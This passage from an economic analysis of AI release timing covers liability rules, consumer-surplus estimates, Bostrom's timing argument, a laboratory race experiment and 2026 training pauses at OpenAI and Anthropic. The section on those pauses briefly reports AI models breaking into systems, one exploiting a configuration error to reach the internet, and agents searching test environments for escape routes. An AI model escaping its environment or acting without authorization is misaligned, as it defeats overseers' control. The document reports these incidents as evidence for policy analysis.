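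(1 − p) − pL > 0, which holds when p is below 1 / (1 + L).

Society gains from the release if

(1 + C)(1 − p) − pD > 0, which holds when p is below (1 + C) / (1 + C + D).

The developer's cutoff is higher than society's when

D/L > 1 + C.

The left side is the total harm divided by the developer's liability, and the right side is the total benefit divided by its profit. The developer releases too readily if the left side is larger and too rarely if the right side is larger. It is therefore too reckless when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

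Suppose a safe system earns its developer $100 million and gives users another $400 million, so the developer collects 20% of the benefit. A failure does $1 billion of harm in total.

| Share of the harm the developer pays | Developer's cutoff | Society's cutoff |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 33.3% |

Making the developer pay for all the harm, which may sound like the obvious rule, would make it much too cautious here. Choi and colleagues' rule is to set liability at

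L = D / (1 + C),

which is $200 million in this example. Society's gains are then always five times the developer's profit, and its losses are always five times the developer's liability. The developer and society therefore rank every plan in the same order, including plans to test first and release later.

### Where the liability rule stops working

The rule works only if a court or regulator knows both the harm and how much users gain from safe systems, and if the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and a failure would do $1 trillion of harm. Under the rule it would owe $200 billion, but it can lose only $10 billion, or 1% of the harm, while it collects 20% of the benefit. It will release at risks up to about 1%, roughly 20 times the risk society should accept. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would help only up to the amount the developer and its insurers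 could raise.

Bankruptcy therefore makes the rule least effective for the largest failures. For smaller failures, liability may be enough to make a single developer's incentives match society's.

With two developers, the same liability rule, correctly set, makes their joint profit a good guide to social welfare, but each still pursues its own profit, so the rule stops neither racing nor free-riding. Suppose we add users to the duopoly examples and make society's benefits and harms both five times the industry's, so that a failure costs society $500 million. At a risk of 54% with the better test, the companies race and both release early, which is worth $190 million to society, while waiting would be worth $204 million. At 62% with the weaker test, free-riding means that neither releases early, and society gets $54 million instead of the $70 million from an early release.

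### When large harm favours waiting

Choi and colleagues also ask what society should want when a failure would do very great harm. They find that it is better for both companies to wait than for both to release early, as long as the second period doesn't count for much more than the first. With identical systems, the weight on the second period has to be below

1 / (1 − β²),

where β is the share of unsafe systems that each company's test catches. The limit is 1.33 if the tests catch half of them and 10.3 if they catch 95%.

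Releasing an unsafe system early is certain to do harm now. If both companies wait, the harm occurs later, and only if at least one test misses the danger. Waiting therefore always reduces the expected harm when the two periods count equally. But if the later period counts for much more, perhaps because many more people will be using AI by then, it can be better to discover the danger early, even if that takes a failure.

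"Waiting" here includes releasing later if the tests are clean, which may also be too dangerous. In the example with a 54% risk and the better test, waiting is better than releasing early if a failure would do more than $472 million of harm. But if a failure would do more than about $4.4 billion of harm, even a release after clean tests does more harm than good on average, so society should want no release in either period.

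### Adding the public to the running example

The following calculation is original and extends Keller and Rady's model of breakdowns. Suppose that each developer's system also gives outsiders a benefit of y a year while it is in use, and that each failure costs outsiders x. A planner who counts everyone should have all N developers deploy when p is below

(r + Nλ)(s + y) / [λ(r(h + (N − 1)e + x) + N(s + y))].

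This is the joint cutoff with the yearly value of each system raised from s to s + y and the cost of a failure raised by x.

Let y be 4, or $400 million a year, so developers again collect a fifth of the benefit. The other figures are the same as before, including the $4 billion loss to the developer whose system fails. The table gives the social cutoff for two developers, both when the rival also loses $4 billion and when it does not.

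| Outside harm per failure | Social cutoff if the rival loses nothing | Social cutoff if the rival also loses $4 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| $7 billion | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| $16 billion | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| $32 billion | 27.2% | 25.0% |
| $51 billion | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| $100 billion | 11.0% | 10.6% |

If the rival loses nothing from a company's failure, competitors deploy fully only up to a risk of 19.2%. This limit is too cautious by the social benchmark unless each failure costs outsiders more than $51 billion. The argument that competition makes developers too cautious is therefore strong for ordinary product failures that mainly hurt the company responsible.

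If a failure costs both developers $4 billion, they can sustain full deployment up to a 50% risk of failure. Only $7 billion of outside harm lowers the social cutoff to 50%, and if the harm is any greater, deployment by both at that risk is too reckless. At $20 billion, for example, the social cutoff is 32.9%, so the developers would be too reckless if they followed each other up to 50%. They would be too cautious if they followed their joint interest, because their joint cutoff is only 25%.

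The social and joint cutoffs coincide at $32 billion. The total harm is then $40 billion, which is five times the industry's loss, and the total benefit is also five times the industry's earnings. This applies the ratio test to the whole industry.

### How much of the value developers capture

These results depend heavily on developers' share of the benefit. The best-known estimate for innovation in general comes from the economist William Nordhaus. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total gains, with most of the benefits going to consumers. Innovators captured about 7% at first, but their share shrank as their advantage wore off.

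If the 2.2% figure applied to AI, a developer would be too cautious whenever it expected to pay for more than 2.2% of the harm from a failure. But the figure is an average over several decades and many industries, most of which posed no risk of catastrophe.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user needed about $124 to give them up, compared with $98 in July 2025. Multiplying this by the number of users gives a gain to American consumers of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from growth in the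 number of users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with about $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes earlier figures from two of the same economists, which show a similar gap for 2024. American users gained $97 billion that year, and American revenue was about $7 billion.

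On the 2026 figures, developers would collect at most 8% of the total value, even if all their revenue were profit. This supports the premise that users get most of the benefit, but the exact percentage is unreliable. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, although nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, and the survey answers were hypothetical. Also, 12% of people refused even $500, so the true average could be higher.

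A bigger problem is that the survey measures the value of having chatbots at all, while a developer decides only whether to release one more system now or later. Users in the survey had an average of 2.6 AI products each, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which they think may mean that the tools are close substitutes. If so, users lose far less than the average of $124 a month when one of these tools is delayed.

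### Prices, lost customers and extra trials

A second developer can shift the balance of benefits and harms in at least three ways, not all in the same direction.

Competition lowers prices, which moves some of the benefit from developers to users. Suppose it cuts the industry's profit from $100 million to $60 million and raises users' gain from $400 million to $460 million. The developers' share of the benefit falls from 20% to 11.5%, so the share of the harm they should pay for falls too. If they remain liable for 20% of the harm, they become too cautious. In an extension of their model, Choi and colleagues assume that users gain more from lower prices than developers lose. They still find that waiting is better when the possible harm is large enough and the two periods count equally.

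Lower prices aren't always good for society either. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which cheap AI-generated content makes good human work harder to find. If consumers are sensitive enough to this clutter, a fall in the cost of AI content lowers total welfare even though prices fall. The result is theoretical, but it shows that systems that work as intended can cause some outside harm.

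A developer may also gain by taking customers from its rival, and that part of its gain is worth nothing to society. Suppose A's release earns it $100 million, of which $90 million comes from B's profit, and users gain $50 million from a better product. Society gains only $60 million, so 1 + C in the ratio test is 0.6, and A would release too readily even if it paid for all the harm.

This seriously weakens the first premise of the argument for excessive caution. Even if users receive most of the value of AI in general, a particular developer may gain more from an early release than everyone else combined. In the running example, if the second system gives users only $100 million a year on top of the first one's $400 million, the average outside benefit per system is $250 million. The outside harm needed to make deployment by both at 50% too reckless then falls from $7 billion to $2.5 billion.

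Finally, two releases provide more evidence than one unless the systems are identical or the tests are perfect. Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model, two early releases are always worth at least as much to society as one. At a risk of 62% with the weaker test, a correlation of 0.8 and the same social benefits and harms as before, the second release raises society's expected benefit from $66 million to $94 million.

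That result depends on the model's assumption that the companies split the harm. If each unsafe system did the full $500 million of harm, one early release would still be worth about $62 million to society, but two would cost it $216 million.

### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

Delay usually postpones benefits without eliminating them. In the running example, an outside benefit of $400 million a year that lasts indefinitely is worth $4 billion today. If a developer postpones it by a year, outsiders lose about $380 million, less than a tenth of the total. They lose even less if they can use a rival's product in the meantime.

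How much customers lose from delay also depends on the period measured. In Gan's pacing scenario, the year of safety research loses them 13% of the value of five years of service, but all of the value of the first two years. Under the scenario's central assumption about how productive safety research is, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of research at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

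Developers can also improve safety without delaying new models. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a developer that takes computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from its work on new models. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and new models arrive on the original dates. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. These figures rely on the same forecasters' judgments as before.

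Gan finds that slowing down can sacrifice fewer benefits than other ways of improving safety if customers would get little of the computing power freed when development ends. If they would get most of it, they lose a lot with each month of delay. The benefits lost in a pause therefore depend partly on what the company would otherwise have done with its computers.

### When the stakes are life and death

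The harm from delay is much harder to dismiss if advanced AI could save lives, because people who die while waiting never benefit. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) studies how long society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6, on a scale where a 1% rise in today's consumption adds 0.01 to that value. Society can take a single gamble that either makes everyone ten times richer or kills everyone. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the gain is 2.3, and society should accept an extinction risk of up to 28%. If the value of extra consumption instead falls with the square of consumption,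 the gain is only 0.9 and the limit is 13%. Making people a hundred times richer would raise the first limit to 43% but the second only to 14%.

Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. If AI also doubled lifespans, the second limit would rise from 13% to 57%. Jones likewise finds that society should accept far more risk if AI can reduce mortality.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning furthest. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and he considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they could have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the probability that it killed everyone was below

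1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare an immediate launch with no launch at all. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer, in which case the recommended delay is often a few years. The table gives the delay that would maximize life expectancy, assuming his death rates and an initial risk of 20%.

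| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. If research reduces the risk by 20% a year, people gain an average of 1,120 years of life from an immediate launch, 1,169 from a launch after 3.2 years, and 1,076 from a launch after ten years. By this standard, a race that leads to an immediate launch is too reckless, but waiting ten years is worse.

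*‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden's extension of Jones's model, also allows for safety progress during a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends pauses in some cases where the original did not, which suggests that conclusions about the best delay can be fragile.

### Objections to the life-years argument

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. If we include future generations, a ten-year wait looks much better, because it cuts the risk of extinction to about 2%, compared with 10% after 3.2 years. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be right on that view, and cites earlier work in which he made the same point.

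In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. The reply was that the interests of people alive today are one part of a fuller moral view, and that working out what that part implies is useful. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the 97% figure can't determine how much risk a company may take. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom goes further and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

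The calculation also has little bearing on most commercial releases. Nearly all the benefit comes from medicine that doesn't exist yet, and releasing a better chatbot six months early brings that medicine closer only if it speeds up the research. A company that used the prospect of curing ageing to justify releasing a product early would have to show that doing so would speed up the research.

Companies would not necessarily choose the delay that is best for people in general. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. It also raises the concern that sharing safety techniques with such actors may not always reduce the overall danger.

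Averages also don't show who gains and who bears the risk. In March 2026, chatbot users would have needed an average of about $124 to give up chatbots for a month, but half would have accepted about $11. According to the survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to count users, about 44% of American adults didn't use generative AI, though a serious failure could still harm them.

The same is true of life expectancy. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left would live longer on average as long as the risk of death were below 67%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25%. At a risk of 33%, the average person in Bostrom's calculation would break even, but the person with 60 years left would expect to lose more than six years of life.

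## What experiments and developers' conduct show

The models give different predictions about what developers will do, so we can compare those predictions with how people behaved in a laboratory race and how AI companies behaved in 2026.

- Free-riding: a developer postpones its release when a rival is about to release a similar system. It enters once the rival has a clean record and stays out if the rival's system fails.
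- Racing: developers release at about the same time and cut their testing short when a rival is close.
- Pacing: developers slow down as long as they expect their rivals to do the same.

Another possibility is that a developer deciding whether to wait reacts to its own test results, regulators and costs, and pays little attention to its rivals.

### A laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested part of the racing account in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated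 risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average.

If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money came at the end, when the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

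These rules give the following average earnings, in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice in nine rounds, against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59.0 each | 61.2 each | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 each | 27.2 each | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59.0 each | 6.8 each | 99.4 |

In the two riskier groups, players do far better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, and even in the most dangerous group that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

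After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and people who had accepted bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. The payoffs may partly explain the first result, because raising the maximum from 60% to 90% raises the risk from one Unsafe choice in nine only from 6.7% to 10%.

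The 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions. The researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and they ran the risk levels on different dates. The groups differed in other ways too. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. So the experiment gives only weak evidence about how much the level of risk matters.

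Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. This is the result that bears most on AI companies, but it came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers turned to after their planned tests had found nothing.

The effect looks weaker in the type of analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout. In that analysis, participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (interval about 1.0 to 1.8), compared with 1.9 times in the main analysis. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

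The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another version, the odds fell by about a fifth, which could easily be chance (p = 0.113). By contrast, the estimates suggest that participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

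Free-riding couldn't appear in this experiment because everyone knew the formula for the risk, so nobody could learn about safety from a rival, and nobody could wait and enter later. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. Every group faced the same rivalry, so the data don't show whether people would have acted more safely without a rival or with a smaller prize. Players' reactions to a rival's last choice fit pacing about as well as racing, since people who copy one another can copy restraint too.

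By contrast, participants in the experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein described earlier learned from each other but didn't race. To compare free-riding with racing, an experimenter could give both players technologies of unknown safety, let either player wait and watch the other's results, and vary the reward for going first.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers' conduct is more realistic evidence, but harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The two main reasons it gave were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical"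 level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

Both reasons concern OpenAI's own models. The company also accepted an ongoing increase in computing, estimating that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. Fortune (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued, and that experts estimated the computing for the investigation of the attack had cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI therefore paused some of its work but not all of it, and its own accident is enough to explain the pause.

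Free-riding is a poor explanation for a pause in training. A developer that only wanted to learn from a rival's release could finish its own model and wait to release it until the rival's model had a clean record. It would have reason to stop training only if it wanted to avoid paying for a model it might never release.

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had just found break-ins by its own models, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records. Each company had a reason to stop even if the other had carried on, so the close timing does not show pacing, in which one company slows because the other has.

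Regulation may also have played a part. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet leading models before wide release. A company that expects an official inspection has a reason to fix its problems first, whatever its rivals do.

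OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and after 11 days, on October 1, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models. It gave repairs, testing and better monitoring as its reasons for resuming, and set no condition about what its competitors were doing.

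OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on the announcement would have learned this three weeks late. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. Rivals trying to pace themselves against OpenAI would have had trouble finding out whether it had stopped training and whether its safeguards had improved.

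OpenAI also based its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own evidence of unauthorized behaviour by the model. The decision shows that a developer in a close race will sometimes give up a release, but it doesn't show that a rival's restraint made this possible.

### Pledges and what followed them

People inside the companies describe the pressure that racing models assume. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to the letter, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories know the industry well, but this claim also supports their case for the policy they requested.

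Amodei made his first public call to slow frontier AI development on September 12. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Leading developers might behave this way if each would slow down as long as the others did, but they give up very little by endorsing a slower pace. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there was a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article.

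Companies also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on November 9. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These dates fit a race but don't rule out pacing, because pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep advancing at the speed of safety work and so would still release products. To tell the difference, we would need to know how much capability each company thought its safeguards could support.

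### Anthropic's November delay

The clearest case of a company slowing down without an accident came on November 30, when Amodei disclosed in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. In the central passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

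Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model to help make future models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes this wait as an experiment. OpenAI published its own essay the same day, calling for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. It said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

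Anthropic's November delay didn't depend on what its rivals did. In June it had offered to slow down only if every rival did, which is closer to what the pacing account predicts. Tech Trenches dismissed that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay would make sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if Anthropic was ahead and thought the danger was high enough to justify slowing while others raced. That is possible, but the company had several other reasons to delay.

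Security is the most direct of these. Anthropic was setting up computing systems to make its model weights harder to steal, and moving technical staff to safety work. A company that can't yet protect a more powerful model has a reason to delay building it even if it has no rivals, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

Financial incentives could push a developer toward either caution or speed. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. According to Tech Trenches, it had told investors in an October 26 filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The company also listed the competitive effects of its safety measures among the risks to its business. Because false statements in a prospectus can lead to legal action, the filing is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic did delay pretraining. The filing also suggests that Anthropic thought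 slowing down could hurt its business.

But a slower race might suit investors. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argues that AI companies would find it easier to make a profit if they didn't have to keep spending billions on ever more expensive models. Anthropic's share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the same article. However, the shares also joined a set of global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

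Anthropic's delay may also help it influence regulation. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one, and it helps his case if Anthropic already follows a milder version. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture" because large developers can afford the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. If he is right, a voluntary delay could be a small sacrifice to win rules that hold back competitors. But his objection doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own model before any such rule existed, unless it expected the delay to influence Congress.

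Reputation gives a company another way to influence its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on how this worked at Anthropic. Amodei says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. Safer conduct could spread this way even if no company learned anything new about the danger. But thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race while setting a safety standard that is still much too low.

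The delay may also be smaller than it sounds. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News, but it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders couldn't check the original date, as Tech Trenches complains, or see when pretraining begins.

### Whether anyone waited to learn from a rival

None of the cases above shows a developer waiting so that it could learn from a rival's release, though two come close in some respects.

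In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Such uncertainty makes free-riding worthwhile, but he attributed the delay to the company's own doubts. Anthropic also held back its powerful Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. If it was that far ahead, it had few comparable releases to learn from in the meantime. The decision looks more like a leader giving up some of its advantage, as leaders may do under pacing, than like free-riding.

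The best-documented case of one company learning from another is Anthropic's review of its own tests in July. The evidence came from an accident during testing, and Anthropic hadn't been waiting for it.

The length of the pauses is also evidence against free-riding, at least for severe failures. Suppose two companies have identical systems, each thinks there is a 20% chance that the systems are unsafe, and an unsafe system fails once every five years on average. If one company watches the other's system run for six weeks without a failure, it should lower its estimate only to 19.6%. Even if unsafe systems fail every six months on average, the estimate falls only to 16.6%. A company would therefore learn little from watching a rival for six weeks, though it could strengthen a security system in that time.

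Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If Anthropic acts on that view, it has a reason to delay a system to make it safer, since a rival's accident-free record wouldn't make Anthropic's own system any safer.

Even so, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that developers don't free-ride. A company has little to gain by telling customers and investors that it is letting a competitor take the first risk. It could instead say that it needed more time for testing, which might also be true. Companies may also avoid describing restraint that depends on their rivals. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since an agreement between competitors could look like a cartel.

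### Why release dates can't settle the question

We would expect a cluster of releases like the one in November 2025 if each developer feared coming second. But it could also happen if several companies had been waiting for the first one's results, or if they had finished similar projects at about the same time.

Suppose we initially consider racing, free-riding and pacing equally likely explanations of the industry's behaviour. Suppose also that the chance of such a cluster in a given year is 60% under racing, 40% under free-riding and 30% under pacing. Seeing one cluster should raise our confidence in racing from 33% to 46%. These percentages are invented, but a few release dates could decide between the explanations only if the real chances of a cluster differed much more sharply.

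Planned dates would tell us more. If a company releases a model in June, outsiders can't tell whether it had intended to do so in March, in June or in September. A dated record of its plans would show when it changed its mind and what had just happened. The three accounts predict different changes:

| What a rival does | Free-riding | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a release | Postpone | Bring forward | Bring forward if the rival has exceeded the shared limit |
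| Keeps a clean record after its release | Bring forward | Little further change | Bring forward only if safety work has advanced |
| Credibly pauses | Bring forward, because nobody else will provide evidence | Postpone, because there is less need to hurry | Postpone |

Companies' internal risk estimates would help to separate learning from other motives. If a company brought its release forward after a rival's clean record, but its estimate of the danger hadn't changed, learning probably wasn't the reason. Records of how long testing took, and how long the company had planned for it, would show whether competition had shortened it. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, which Amodei wants the law to require, could keep these records in confidence and publish them later.

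Researchers would need records from many releases, including some that followed a rival's success and some that followed a failure. Even with those records, the summer of 2026 would be hard to interpret, because the attack on Hugging Face had three effects that could each have led a developer to wait. It warned other developers about their own systems, made regulation more likely, and slowed one of their main competitors.
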